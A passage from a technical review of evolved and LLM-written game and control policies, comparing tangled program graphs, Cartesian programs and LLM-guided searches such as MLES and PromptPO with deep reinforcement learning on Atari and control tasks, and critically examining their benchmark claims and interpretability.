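Kelly and Heywood (2017), in *Emergent Tangled Graph Representations for Atari Game Playing Agents*, shrank the input by dividing the screen into 42 by 32 tiles, each five pixels square, and limiting the palette to eight colours. They encoded each tile as one number that records which colours it contains. If the colours are numbered 0 to 7, colour $k$ adds $2^k$, so a tile with colours 0 and 3 has the value $1+8=9$. The tangled program graphs, in which small programs bid to choose the next move, take 1,344 numbers between 0 and 255 as input.

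These numbers are awkward for a person reading the programs. A tile with only colour 7 has the value 128, and a tile with all the other colours has the value 127, so their values differ by only 1 even though the tiles have no colour in common.

The experiment covered 20 games on which DQN, the method that made deep reinforcement learning on Atari famous, had not reached human level. Each game had five evolutionary runs of up to two weeks on a computing cluster. Kelly and Heywood then tested the champions over 30 games. These are some of the average scores:

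| Game | Program graph | DQN | Human tester | Teams in graph | Instructions per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 8,144 | 328 | 4,335 | 21 | 382 |
| Centipede | 34,732 | 8,309 | 11,963 | 28 | 516 |
| Battle Zone | 47,233 | 26,300 | 37,800 | 4 | 123 |
| Bowling | 224 | 42 | 155 | 56 | 585 |
| Alien | 3,383 | 3,069 | 6,875 | 46 | 455 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,156 | 2,311 | 15,693 | 111 | 1,036 |
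| Seaquest | 1,368 | 5,286 | 20,182 | 22 | 392 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 4,367 | 18 | 55 |

Across the 20 games, the graphs beat DQN on 15, tied on one and lost on four. They beat a professional human games tester on seven.

The graphs also took little computation to run. For each decision, the most demanding graph needed about a thousand instructions, while DQN uses more than 800,000 weights. Many graphs ignored most of the screen. The Battle Zone champion read 11% of the tiles, which was enough because the targets are large, and it made little use of the radar display at the top of the screen. In Ms. Pac-Man, where pills lie all over the maze, the champion read 83%.

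As a check, Kelly and Heywood did a run in which they gave the graphs random fitness values, and the champion graphs did not grow. This supports their view that the large graphs in the real runs grew because size helped, although a graph can still contain some useless parts.

The 15 wins are weaker evidence than they look, because the games came from those on which DQN fell short of human level. DQN was originally tested on 49 games, and the 29 on which it did reach human level were left out. Some of the margins are also small. On Alien, the graph led by 314 points, but both players' scores varied by more than 1,000 points from game to game.

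DQN was easy to beat on several of these games, even without evolving programs. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) evolved the weights of neural networks with a very simple algorithm that used mutation and no gradients, with about 1,000 networks in each generation. The evolved networks overtook the fully trained DQN after one generation on Venture, three on Frostbite, five on Asteroids, 11 on Gravitar and 29 on Zaxxon. Kelly and Heywood count all five games among their wins. Such and colleagues found that even random search beat DQN on three of 13 games.

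Kelly and Heywood (2018), in *Emergent solutions to high dimensional multi-task reinforcement learning*, point out that DQN receives several frames stacked together, which removes the flicker. This gave DQN an advantage over the program graphs, which received one frame at a time.

### One graph for three games

A DQN trained on one game usually performs poorly on others, and so do most evolved programs. In *Multi-Task Learning in Atari Video Games with Emergent Tangled Program Graphs*, Kelly and Heywood (2017) tested their earlier champions on games those programs had not been trained on. The Centipede champion scored 0 on Frostbite and 60 on Ms. Pac-Man.

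To evolve a graph that could play three games, the algorithm switched the game at random every ten generations. Fitness was the average score over five episodes of the current game only, so a graph had to be decent at all three to survive for long. The algorithm also protected the best player of each game from deletion. The graph with the highest product of its three average scores at the end was selected as the generalist. Using the product favours graphs that do well on every game, since a score near zero on any one of them makes the product small.

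The first group of games was Centipede, Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, and the second was Asteroids, Battle Zone and Zaxxon. The specialists in this table are the best players of each game from the same runs. DQN used a separate network for each game.

| Game | Specialist graph | Generalist graph | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 30,689 | 14,683 | 8,309 |
| Frostbite | 3,836 | 3,092 | 328 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,127 | 3,988 | 2,311 |
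| Asteroids | 2,389 | 1,431 | 1,629 |
| Battle Zone | 40,933 | 23,700 | 26,300 |
| Zaxxon | 4,484 | 4,364 | 4,977 |

The generalist for the first group beat DQN on all three games. The generalist for the second group scored lower than DQN on all three, but Kelly and Heywood call this a match because the differences were not statistically significant. With scores that vary this much, 30 test episodes could easily be too few to detect a real difference of 10 or 15%. Kelly and Heywood had also picked six games on which single-game graphs had already matched or beaten DQN.

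Some of the strategies required planning. The Frostbite champion spent about 1,000 frames jumping between ice floes to build an igloo, then about 200 frames walking to the door to reach the next level. The Ms. Pac-Man champion went straight to a power pill and then ate the ghosts nearby. In one generalist graph for these games, the root team took part in every decision, and seven teams contributed to both Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man. The other teams each contributed to only one game.

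On Centipede, one graph in the first generation, before any selection, output "up, right and fire" in every frame and scored 12,890. This was higher than the scores of DQN and the human tester, and not far below the finished generalist's 14,683. The generalist's win over DQN on Centipede is therefore weak evidence of its skill.

Most later claims for the method rest on the same two papers. In a doctoral thesis, Kelly (2018) states that the graphs "broadly match the quality of several deep learning methods" while using far less computation. By 2019, Kelly and colleagues could also cite results in VizDoom, a first-person shooter that has a larger image than the Atari games and shows the player less of the game world at once.

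When Kelly and Heywood retested the single-game champions for the multi-game paper, the Frostbite average fell from 8,144 to 5,358 and the Ms. Pac-Man average rose from 5,156 to 7,920. Averages over 30 games should not change that much by chance. The retest may have used champions from different runs, in which case a single score per game does not show how much the runs differ.

### Functions that act on whole images

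The other way to handle the pixel problem is to keep the full picture and give the programs more powerful functions. Wilson and colleagues fed the red, green and blue layers of the screen to Cartesian programs as three tables of numbers. The programs' functions can act on a whole table in one step. Some, such as "multiply" and "greater than", treat every pixel separately and return another table. Others reduce a table to one number, such as its mean, maximum or standard deviation. A third kind splits, reverses or joins tables.

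For example, a picture might have a single row of four pixels, (0, 0, 1, 0), in which the 1 is a bright enemy. One function returns the values before the midpoint, (0, 0), and another returns the values after it, (1, 0). Their means are 0 and 0.5. If the first mean is the score for "left" and the second is the score for "right", the player moves right, towards the enemy. This takes four nodes, however many pixels the picture has.

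If one evaluation was one game, the limit of 10,000 evaluations capped a run at 180 million frames, close to the 200 million on which DQN trained. The evolutionary settings were tuned separately on nine of the Atari games, including Pong, Boxing, Centipede and Kung-Fu Master, and this total does not include the frames used for tuning.

Wilson and colleagues describe results on 61 games, but their table lists 56. It gives their average score over five runs beside published scores for five deep networks: three refinements of DQN and two versions of A3C, a method that trains a policy and a critic together. It also includes scores for tangled program graphs and for HyperNEAT, which evolves neural networks. The evolved programs had the highest score of any artificial player on eight games: Asteroids, Defender, Gravitar, James Bond, Kung-Fu Master, Pong, Solaris and Yars' Revenge. They tied with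 HyperNEAT on Pitfall.

| Game | Evolved program | Best deep network in the table | Human tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kung-Fu Master | 57,400 | 40,835 | 22,736 |
| Asteroids | 9,412 | 5,093 | 13,157 |
| Gravitar | 2,350 | 320 | 2,672 |
| Boxing | 38.4 | 77.3 | 4.3 |
| Breakout | 13.2 | 766.8 | 31.8 |
| Enduro | 56.8 | 2,077 | 310 |
| Space Invaders | 1,001 | 23,846 | 1,652 |
| Seaquest | 724 | 39,097 | 20,182 |

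Across the whole table, the programs beat all five deep networks on 18 of the 56 games, and they beat the human on 15 of the 50 or so games that have a human score. The human comparison counts Battle Zone as a loss because the table's human score of 3,800 is probably missing a digit. Kelly and Heywood give 37,800 for the same tester. Program graphs have scores for only 20 games, and six of the eight overall wins, including Kung-Fu Master, are on games where they have none.

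On Defender, all five runs scored very close to their average of 993,010, which is more than four times the best deep network's score. Scores so uniform and so near a million may reflect a quirk in how the game counts points.

The program did badly on many well-known games. In Breakout, where the player has to keep returning a ball, it scored less than half as much as the human and about a fiftieth as much as the best network. It scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Tutankham.

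At least some of the deep networks' scores also come from a harder test. Such and colleagues note that the published A3C scores come from games that start at points sampled from human play, where a network may face positions it has never seen. The other deep-network scores in the table appear to come from the same kind of test. Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, scores 1,033 on Alien in this table, while the original DQN scores 3,069 in Kelly and Heywood's table, and the improvement is unlikely to have lowered the score by two-thirds. The evolved program's score of 1,978 on Alien is higher than that of every deep network in this table but lower than the original DQN's.

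### Strategies read from the programs

Wilson and colleagues worked out how some of the programs play by tracing their active nodes and watching the nodes' values during a game. The Kung-Fu Master program alternates between two moves, a punch from a crouch and a step to the side. It usually chooses the punch because of the average brightness of one colour layer. Crouching avoids about half the bullets, the punch is enough to defeat the enemies, and the sideways steps dodge some close-range attacks. One author tried the crouching punch by hand, scored higher than with normal play, and adopted it.

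In Centipede, an early program has only one working output, "down, left and fire". The player slides into the bottom left corner, which most enemies do not reach, and shoots continuously without using the screen image. Later programs use the image to dodge an approaching enemy, but most go back to the corner afterwards.

The Boxing program moves towards the opponent with a series of jabs until it has pinned the other boxer against the ropes. It must constantly respond to the opponent's position, so it is harder to read than the others.

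Selection on the total score favours simple strategies for the same reason it favoured hoppers that stand still. A program that always uses the crouching punch beats one that is still learning when a kick would be better. Wilson and colleagues describe such strategies as local optima, which small changes only make worse. They also noticed that the three evolutionary methods tended to do well on the same games, and the deep networks on others. On Centipede, for example, all three evolutionary methods scored above 24,000 and no deep network in the table reached 5,000. The evolutionary methods select players by their scores over whole games, while the deep methods learn from individual frames.

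Later work tried to make it easier to understand how a policy uses the screen image. Wilson's 2023 slides show a Bowling player made of two evolved parts, one that reduces the image to positions on a small grid and one that picks the action. The whole policy is to press the button when the bowler is in cell (5, 2), press down when the ball leaves the hand, and press up when the ball is in cell (4, 3) or (4, 5). The slides still list images among the difficult inputs.

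### Memorised action sequences

Without added randomness, an Atari game responds the same way to the same actions. A player can then succeed by repeating a fixed sequence, such as "right for 40 frames, jump, left for 12 frames", without looking at the screen.

Wilson and colleagues report that, in a 2014 study, Hausknecht, Lehman, Miikkulainen and Stone evolved neural networks for 61 Atari games with different kinds of input. One kind was random noise that was the same in every game. Each frame had its own noise pattern, so a network could use the noise like a clock and attach an action to each pattern. Controllers with noise as input had the best score on seven games, while those that saw the actual pixels had the best score on only five.

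The usual remedy is to make the game repeat the player's previous action, instead of using the new one, with probability 0.25 in each frame. If a memorised sequence depends on ten changes of action in exactly the right frames, all ten succeed with probability $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%, whereas a player that responds to the screen can correct for the delay.

In *Interpretable pipelines with evolutionarily optimized modules for reinforcement learning tasks* (Custode and Iacca, 2022), interpretable policies for Atari games got results comparable to black-box methods when the game was predictable, but did much worse when it skipped frames at random. Some of the policies may have relied on exact timing. But random skips also make a game harder for policies that respond to the screen, so the drop in performance should be compared with a neural network's drop under the same change.

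Kelly and Heywood repeated the previous action at random with a probability of 0.25, as did Wilson and colleagues, so long memorised sequences are unlikely to explain their scores. The repeats don't affect a player that always presses the same buttons, and both of the blind Centipede strategies passed this random-repeat test. A simple further control would be to play a whole game with each of the 18 actions on its own and report the best score. Running the finished program with a blank screen would show how much of its score depends on the picture.

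### Training under several conditions

*Analyzing Interpretable Visual Control Policy Search and Synthesis* reports the most recent results. Berghegger, De La Torre and colleagues (2026) evolved graph programs for Pong, Freeway and Bowling, and scored each program under several conditions to keep evolution from settling on strategies that work in only one situation.

Suppose a trick earns 30 points under one condition and 5 under each of two others, while a player that reacts to the screen earns 20 under all three. Training on the first condition alone selects the trick, but training on all three selects the player that reacts to the screen, because it averages 20 points and the trick averages 13.3.

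To study the search itself, the group drew search trajectory networks, which are maps where each point is a kind of solution that a run passed through and arrows show the order. A point is an attractor if runs from different starting points end up there and stay. The maps confirmed that the search had strong local optima of this kind. Training under several conditions weakened their effect, but evolution still got stuck in them.

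Berghegger and colleagues also entered the work for an annual prize for "human-competitive" results from evolutionary computation. Their entry gives these scores:

| Game | Evolved, average | Evolved, best | Human average | Deep reinforcement learning, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.47 | 21 | 14.6 | 21 |
| Freeway | 26.09 | 28 | 29.6 | 34 |
| Bowling | 172.2 | 223 | 160.7 | over 200 |

The entry describes the results as comparable to human play and state-of-the-art methods. By average score, the programs beat the human on two games and lost on Freeway, where even their best score was below the human average. The comparison with deep reinforcement learning uses best scores, and on Bowling the programs' best score was 51 points above their average. According to the entry, reinforcement learning studies generally report best scores, but the DQN scores in Kelly and Heywood's table are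 averages with a measure of spread.

The new averages are not clearly higher than those of earlier evolved programs. The Cartesian programs of 2018 averaged 20 on Pong, 28.2 on Freeway and 85.8 on Bowling, and only the new Bowling score is higher. That score is still below the 224 that the program graph of 2017 averaged on Bowling. If the new tests also included varied conditions, they may have been harder, which would make the scores more impressive than they look here.

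Three games are too few to support a claim about Atari in general. Pong also barely distinguishes a good player from an excellent one, because the score cannot go above 21. None of the three resembles Breakout or Space Invaders, the kind of game on which the 2018 programs fell far behind. *Evolution of Inherently Interpretable Visual Control Policies* (2025) also uses three Atari games as its test, and compares the evolved graphs with standard explanations of neural networks.

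### Human scores as a yardstick

Points mean different things in different games, so researchers often convert them to a human-normalised score:

$$100\times\frac{\text{score}-\text{random score}}{\text{human score}-\text{random score}}$$

Random play gets 0 and the human tester gets 100. Kelly and Heywood used the same formula with DQN in place of the human.

This percentage can mislead when the human score is low. In Boxing, the tester won by an average of only 4.3 points. If random play scores about zero, the evolved program's 38.4 is roughly 890% of human level, but half the score of the best network in the table. Averages across games can also mislead. The program scored about 15 times as much as the tester on James Bond, so a player with that result and zero on 14 other games would average about 100%.

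Some scores above the human tester's may not reflect skill. In Tennis, the evolved program averaged exactly 0, while the tester lost by an average of 8.9 points. A player who never lets a point finish would also get 0. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the Cartesian programs, the program graphs and HyperNEAT all scored exactly 2, which suggests that they found the same trick. The human scores are also averages for a professional tester, well below the best a person can do.

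Deep reinforcement learning has moved far beyond the networks in these tables. Agent57, which DeepMind published in 2020, scored above the human average on all 57 games in the usual suite after training on billions of frames. One of those games was Montezuma's Revenge, on which the program graphs and the Cartesian programs both scored zero. Other researchers have reduced the play needed for training. EfficientZero, from 2021, passed the human score on a typical game in a set of 26 after about two hours of play per game. The 2018 Cartesian programs had a limit of 10,000 games per run, which can take more than 800 hours of play.

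## Experiments in which a language model writes the programs

Random mutation and crossover usually make a working controller worse, so genetic programming needs many evaluations to find an improvement. Since 2022, several groups have instead used a large language model to write the new programs. Such a model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, including code. Its prompt describes the task and contains one or more parent programs, usually with their scores, and the model outputs a new program.

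On two standard tasks, one system of this kind evolved Python policies that did about as well as PPO networks trained on the same number of episodes. It is less clear how much of that success came from evolution rather than from pre-existing controllers.

### Language models as mutation operators

*Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) points out that blindly changing ordinary code character by character creates a combinatorial explosion of possible edits, most of which produce code that does not run. Traditional genetic programming avoids this problem by using a small set of functions that fit together in any combination.

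In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) mutated programs with a language model trained on programmers' edits and the short messages that describe them. For each mutation, their software picked a generic message at random and the model edited the program to match. Combined with MAP-Elites, the model produced hundreds of thousands of Python programs that each built a working simulated walker. Later systems use the same idea to write policies.

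Having a language model write the programs removes the fixed function set, because a policy can use anything in Python, including image-processing libraries. The search also starts with prior knowledge, since the model was trained on text about braking, balancing and steering. However, each offspring takes much longer to generate. Hein's mountain car runs had 100 programs in each of 1,000 generations, while the main experiment below allows 2,000 new programs in total, each of which takes the model about 20 seconds to write.

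Lehman and colleagues present their method as genetic programming with a better mutation operator. Others treat it as a different method, because genetic programming normally means random changes to a defined set of parts, and nobody can list the changes a language model might make or their probabilities. Some systems also have no population. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026), for example, describes a single coding agent that repeatedly revises a controller and records its scores and failed ideas. If the language model supplies most of the good ideas, a high score is weak evidence that selection and recombination are effective.

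### How MLES works

*Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents MLES, a system built around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts text and images. For each policy, MLES stores the Python code, a one-sentence description of the strategy, a score, and an image of the policy's behavior.

The system keeps a pool of 16 policies and favours the best ones as parents. A policy's chance of selection is proportional to $e^{-cr}$, where $r$ is its rank and $c$ sets how steeply the chance falls. Four operators then produce offspring, each with its own prompt:

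| Operator | Material in the prompt | Request to the model |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | several parents | write a policy of a totally different form |
| E2 | several parents | find the idea they share and build a new policy on it |
| M1_M | one parent and its image | explain the weaknesses and improve the logic |
| M2_M | one parent and its image | choose better values for the constants |

E2 acts like crossover, and the last two operators are forms of mutation. The system runs each new policy, adds it to the pool, and keeps the best 16.

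Each image shows a whole episode. For Lunar Lander, the software overlays semi-transparent frames to show the craft's path and tilt. For Car Racing, it draws the car's path on a map of the track and marks the car's field of view at regular intervals, so the marks are closer together where the car was slow.

An image can reveal a fault that the score does not reflect. Hu and colleagues show two policies that both covered 100% of the same track. One drove sensibly, while the other, which came from a search without images, ran far off the road at the last bend and needed a large correction to get back.

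### Equal budgets, similar scores

In Lunar Lander, a policy reads eight numbers and chooses one of four engine commands. In Car Racing, it reads a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels and sets the steering, throttle and brake. Each MLES run made 2,000 requests to the model. MLES evaluated each policy from five starts in Lunar Lander and on four tracks in Car Racing, which gives budgets of 10,000 and 8,000 episodes. The deep reinforcement learning baselines, PPO and DQN, had the same budgets.

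The Car Racing score is the percentage of the track covered. The Lunar Lander score is

$$0.6\,\frac{R}{200}+0.2\left(1-\min\left(\frac{C}{100},1\right)\right)+0.2\,S$$

where $R$ is the average return, $C$ is the average fuel use and $S$ is the share of successful landings. These are averages over five runs, with ten new starts or tracks for the tests:

| Method | Lander, training | Lander, test | Racing, training | Racing, test |
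|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.629 | 0.653 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Search without images | 1.053 | 0.776 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| DQN | 1.017 | 0.508 | 79.8 | 71.7 |
| PPO | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.2 | 94.5 |

In the tests, PPO scored slightly higher on Lunar Lander and MLES scored slightly higher on Car Racing. Hu and colleagues give no measure of spread for the test scores. If a good landing returns about 270 points and a crash about −100, one extra crash in 50 test landings lowers the Lunar Lander average by about 0.026, which is close to the 0.027 gap between MLES and PPO.

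The comparison was not entirely fair to PPO, even though both methods had the same number of episodes. MLES selected policies by the scores in the table, while PPO trained on each game's standard reward, which in Car Racing also penalises every frame that passes. PPO's learning rate was about a tenth of a common default, and its results might have improved with more training. In a separate replication study, *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained PPO on Lunar Lander and got an average return of 115 after a million steps and 266 after ten million. The 10,000 episodes in the MLES comparison amount to at most ten million steps if each has the usual limit of 1,000, and most landings are much shorter.

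However, the relevant budget may be money or time. A Car Racing run cost about $0.42 in model fees and took six and a half hours, compared with almost 33 hours for PPO. Part of the time difference came from running eight evaluations in parallel.

MLES's Lunar Lander score fell by about a quarter between training and testing, which is unsurprising with only five training starts. Hu and colleagues recovered some of the loss by letting all 16 policies in the final pool vote on each action, which raised the test score to 0.901, above PPO's. But anyone who wants to understand the decisions must then read 16 programs instead of one.

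The study has no conventional genetic programming baseline. Hu and colleagues explain that such methods depend on hand-designed languages and would take considerable effort to adapt. This is reasonable for driving from pixels but less convincing for Lunar Lander, where Videau's evolved trees had already outscored a neural network on a version with continuous engine controls. Without a baseline tested on the same starts, we can't tell whether 2,000 offspring written by a language model are better than a million from conventional genetic programming, which needs much less computation to produce each one.

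### The contribution of the images

The "search without images" in the table is Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), the earlier method that MLES builds on. Both started from the same population and used the same language model. Adding images raised the test score from 0.776 to 0.819 on Lunar Lander and from 79.3 to 96.4 on Car Racing. The benefit was much larger on Car Racing, where behaviour is hard to describe with a few numbers.

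Hu and colleagues also tested MLES with parts removed, running each variant three times. On Car Racing, removing any one of the four operators lowered the training score by 10 to 14%. On Lunar Lander, removing E1 or E2 made almost no difference, but removing M1_M and M2_M together left the score at 0.629, the same as the starting program's.

They treat that collapse as strong support for visual feedback, but the variant lacked both images and any operator for improving an existing policy. EoH, which has text-only versions of both operators, reached 1.053 in training. The collapse is therefore evidence that the search needs to modify existing policies, and only the smaller gap between EoH and MLES measures the value of the images.

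A further test compared different kinds of feedback on Lunar Lander over two generations. The best policy improved by 1.2% with no record of behaviour, by 3.6% with a list of coordinates, and by 4.4% with an image. A text record therefore gave most of the improvement that an image did. The test may also favour images, because its five starting populations came from points just before MLES itself made substantial progress.

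### Starting programs and remembered controllers

For Lunar Lander, MLES started from a complete controller rather than random code. This controller tilts the craft towards the pad and fires the main engine when the craft is too low or falling too fast. Its structure and constants fit Kundu's description of the example controller that comes with Gymnasium, the software package that contains the game.

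The final policy has the same variables and the same order of tests as the starting program. Evolution changed most of the constants and altered the target height, which was

$$0.55\,|x|\quad\text{and became}\quad 0.3\,|x|+0.7\,v_y^2$$

Here $x$ is the horizontal distance from the pad and $v_y$ is the vertical speed. When the craft is level and directly above the pad at a height of 0.5, the starting program fires the main engine once the craft falls faster than 0.60, while the evolved program fires it only above 0.71. The new term makes physical sense because the distance needed to stop grows with the square of the speed, but it only refines a known controller.

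Even the size of the improvement is uncertain. Kundu measured an average return of 257 for Gymnasium's controller over 100 episodes. By the formula above, that return gives a score of 0.77 before any credit for fuel or successful landings, yet the starting program scored only 0.653 in the MLES tests. The ten test starts may have been unusually hard, or the two set-ups may have differed in some other way.

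Hu and colleagues repeated the search without a starting program. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.667 in training on Lunar Lander, barely more than the starting program's 0.629, and 92.0 on Car Racing. GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, reached 1.013 on Lunar Lander and 100 on Car Racing. Only the weaker model therefore needed the starting program on Lunar Lander. MLES balanced a pole for the full 500 steps from all ten test positions with or without a starting program, although a three-node tree is enough for that kind of task.

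Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with Lunar Lander in *Code Evolution for Control*, where GPT-4o wrote the whole first population. After about 45 requests, EoH averaged a return of 6. A version whose prompts included failure statistics and hints about the task averaged 67, and with 200 requests it reached 144. PPO averaged 214 after a similar number of simulated steps. The evolved policy landed successfully in 70% of episodes and PPO in 60%, a difference of one landing if these rates, like the fitness scores, come from ten episodes.

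Prior knowledge remains even without a starting program. The Car Racing prompt lists the colours of the road and the grass, and warns against accelerating in sharp turns. The language model may also remember published solutions. Kundu tested this by asking Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, to write the weights of small control networks in one reply, without testing them. For Lunar Lander, it rebuilt Gymnasium's example controller inside the network from memory. Its five attempts had average returns between 250 and 261, close to PPO's 266 after ten million steps.

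For the Atari game Breakout, the input was the console's 128 bytes of memory, and the prompt did not include the meaning of any byte. Claude correctly used byte 99 for the ball and byte 72 for the paddle, which it had learned from published annotations. Its best network scored 51, compared with 27.5 for PPO. On Acrobot, where it had no fast textbook solution to draw on, its two finished networks scored −173 and −284, far below the −91 of a briefly trained PPO network.

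These were network weights, not programs, but a model that writes Python can use the same knowledge. Recall was not the only factor, since Claude's Acrobot score rose to −83 when it could test its network in 25 batches of episodes and revise it.

If a language model reproduces a solution from its training data, the benchmark is a less reliable guide to how the method will do on a machine that nobody has written about. The solution is still as good as a new one for an engineer who wants a working lander.

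### Reading the evolved code

To check readability, Hu and colleagues asked 20 graduate students with a computer science background to review the policies. The students said they could understand the code and found its comments particularly helpful. Hu and colleagues do not report whether the students could predict what a policy would do, and the study had no comparison group.

Some of those comments are wrong. In the published Lunar Lander policy, the comment on one branch refers to the right engine, but the branch fires the left one. In the Car Racing policy, a comment describes a "gradual increase" in throttle on straights. The program resets the throttle to zero at every step before adding 0.05, so once the car is moving, the throttle on a straight stays at 0.05. When the steering is at 0.6, the throttle is 0.4, eight times as much. The program also creates colour masks for the grass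 and the kerbs that it never uses, much like the introns of linear genetic programming.

All of this is visible in the code, which is an advantage over a neural network. But the comments will mislead a reader about how the car drives. The language model writes the comments and strategy descriptions, and selection acts only on the score, so nothing in the search corrects an explanation that does not match the code.

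### Stronger models and more tasks

*When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) tested a wider range of problems with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its system, PromptPO, has the model write ten policies per round, runs them all, and puts the best one and a short written assessment into the next prompt. PromptPO matched or beat the best of several deep reinforcement learning algorithms on 15 of 19 tasks, and on 11 of the 19 it needed less than a tenth as many interactions.

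The count of 15 includes two grid worlds that neither approach solved. The comparison is also deliberately uneven, because PromptPO received the source code of the reward function and had the model's prior knowledge, while the networks started from random weights. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill argue that this is the choice practitioners face.

The PromptPO researchers also took precautions against recall. In an early test, the model reproduced a maze layout from public documentation without internet access, so they drew a new maze. They also randomly generated five grid worlds, with several kinds of cell whose effects the prompt did not explain. PromptPO matched the networks on all five, with policies that ran standard route-planning algorithms at every step. This is better evidence of general ability than a score on Lunar Lander. These policies are readable in a limited sense, because the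 algorithm is clear but a person can't work out the next move without running it.

PromptPO did worse than the networks on four of the six MuJoCo tasks, including the hopper, ant and half cheetah. It did well with a robotic arm whose actions are hand movements rather than joint torques. Its controllers for all these robots were proportional, meaning they push in proportion to the distance from a target. This suits moving a hand to a button, but it is harder to choose a target for each joint of a running cheetah.

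*Code to Control* used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to write programs that play six Atari games. Separate software turned each frame into a list of objects with positions and velocities, so the programs did not have to read pixels. In each run, the model revised one program up to 20 times after reading a record of the program's play. The programs beat PPO on all six games when PPO had 100,000 steps of training. When PPO had 20 million steps, it beat the programs on Pong, Breakout and Freeway but still trailed them on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby.

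In Pong, one program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, and the paddle kept arriving late. The language model changed the target to the height the ball would reach five steps later, and the score rose from −8 to 18. Most revisions were less successful, with 72% of all episodes scoring below the best so far in their run. Each reported score comes from a run's best episode, so it is probably higher than the program's average.

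*AutoHarness* (2026) compared the scores of programs written with Gemini 2.5 Flash to those of GPT-5.2, a much larger model that chose every move during play, on 16 single-player text games. The programs scored higher in three games, lower in five and tied in eight. They cost almost nothing to run, while the experiments with GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

Numerical constants are still difficult to choose in programs for robots, as they are in conventional genetic programming. One remedy is for the language model to write the program's structure and a separate optimiser to choose the numbers. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) reports that this produced better policies, and sooner, than a search by the language model alone. The programs had fewer than 35 lines, and all except the one for a four-legged robot had fewer than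 ten adjustable numbers.

*Code to Control* does the same on the MuJoCo tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 writes formulas for quantities such as posture and forward motion, and the random search of Mania and colleagues finds the weights that combine them into joint torques. The half cheetah scored 3,959 and ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps. The paper has no PPO or SAC baseline for these tasks, but the half cheetah's score is close to MAPLE's and about a third of SAC's in the tests by Vincze's group.

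## Studies of whether the programs can be understood

Papers on evolved controllers usually describe their programs as interpretable but support the claim in different ways. Some report how small the programs are. In others, the authors read a program themselves and explain how it works. A few researchers give policies to other people and check what those people can do with them.

Researchers have to test other people to find out whether anyone besides a paper's author could predict the controller's next action or find a fault in it. A size measure can show only that one program has less to read than another, and an author's own reading of a program shows only that one expert, who has usually watched the controller run, could make sense of it.

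### Size and speed in place of a reader

Hein's complexity count suits formulas made from the same small set of parts, but it is less useful for comparing a formula with a decision tree or a neural network. Kohler and colleagues wanted measures that would work for any policy and need no human subjects.

The study started with neural networks trained on 16 tasks, including cart-pole, several MuJoCo robots, and Atari games in which the policy receives a list of objects instead of pixels. It then fitted thousands of small policies to the networks' actions. These policies were weighted sums of the inputs, decision trees (some with tests that combine several inputs), and very small neural networks.

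The group rewrote each policy as a plain program that spells out every multiplication, addition and comparison. Otherwise, a network would seem to need less computation than it does, because software libraries multiply whole tables of numbers in one fast operation. They then measured how long each program takes to compute one action and how much memory it needs. They used the time as a proxy for the effort of working out one action by hand, and the memory as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

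These measures can rank the same policies differently. Suppose two policies play Lunar Lander, which has eight readings and four commands. One is a balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves and 1,023 tests, but each decision passes through only ten of those tests. The other is a network with two hidden layers of 16 units. Its 448 weights take less memory than the tree, but every decision uses all of them. A single decision is therefore easier to follow in the tree, although the network is smaller, and few people would call either policy readable.

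Kohler and colleagues compared their results with published user studies rather than running their own, and found that both led to similar conclusions about which kinds of policy are easier to interpret. This is reasonable support for using the measures to compare broad classes, such as trees and networks, but much weaker support for claiming that a formula with 20 parts is easier to understand than one with 25.

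These results show that making a policy more readable does not always lower its return. But the best kind of policy varied from task to task, so an engineer can't use the results to decide which kind to pick for a new robot.

All of these policies were copies of neural networks, so a small policy may have done badly because it imitated its network poorly. A direct search for return might have found a better policy of the same size. Luck may also explain some of the advantage in cases where a small policy beat a larger one, since the best of several thousand candidates will tend to include a few lucky ones. The study included no evolved programs, so it provides no direct evidence about them.

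Like the complexity count, neither measure reflects meaning. Renaming `s[7]` as `torso_pitch` makes a program much easier to read, but the program runs no faster and, if anything, gets longer. A computer can also quickly calculate a sine that would be nearly impossible for a person to work out in their head.

### A formula that simplifies well

Wilson printed two of Videau's evolved controllers as Python code in his 2023 slides, so anyone can try to read them. The shorter one has to swing a hanging pole upright on a cart and keep it there. The code refers to the sensor readings only by number. In the order that the Bullet simulator uses for this task, and with the constants rounded, it computes

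$$a=\dot\theta+6.61\sin\theta-\cos\theta+e^{w}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of the pole from upright and $\dot\theta$ is its rate of change. The exponent $w$ is the cart's speed $v$ if $\sin\theta$ is above −0.757, and $15v$ otherwise.

The exponential looks mysterious until the pole is nearly upright and the cart is moving slowly. Then $\sin\theta$ is close to $\theta$, $\cos\theta$ is close to 1, and $e^{v}$ is close to $1+v$. The two 1s cancel, which leaves

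$$a\approx\dot\theta+6.61\,\theta+v$$

This is an ordinary balance controller. Like the invented controller $2\theta+\dot\theta$ from earlier, it pushes the cart towards the side the pole leans to, but it also has a term for the cart's speed. The formula doesn't include the cart's position, so nothing in it brings the cart back to the middle of its track.

The approximation explains how the controller balances the pole but not how it gets the pole upright. With the pole hanging still, the formula gives $a=2$, a push to the right, but what happens next depends on how the cart and pole respond.

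### The three-line hopper

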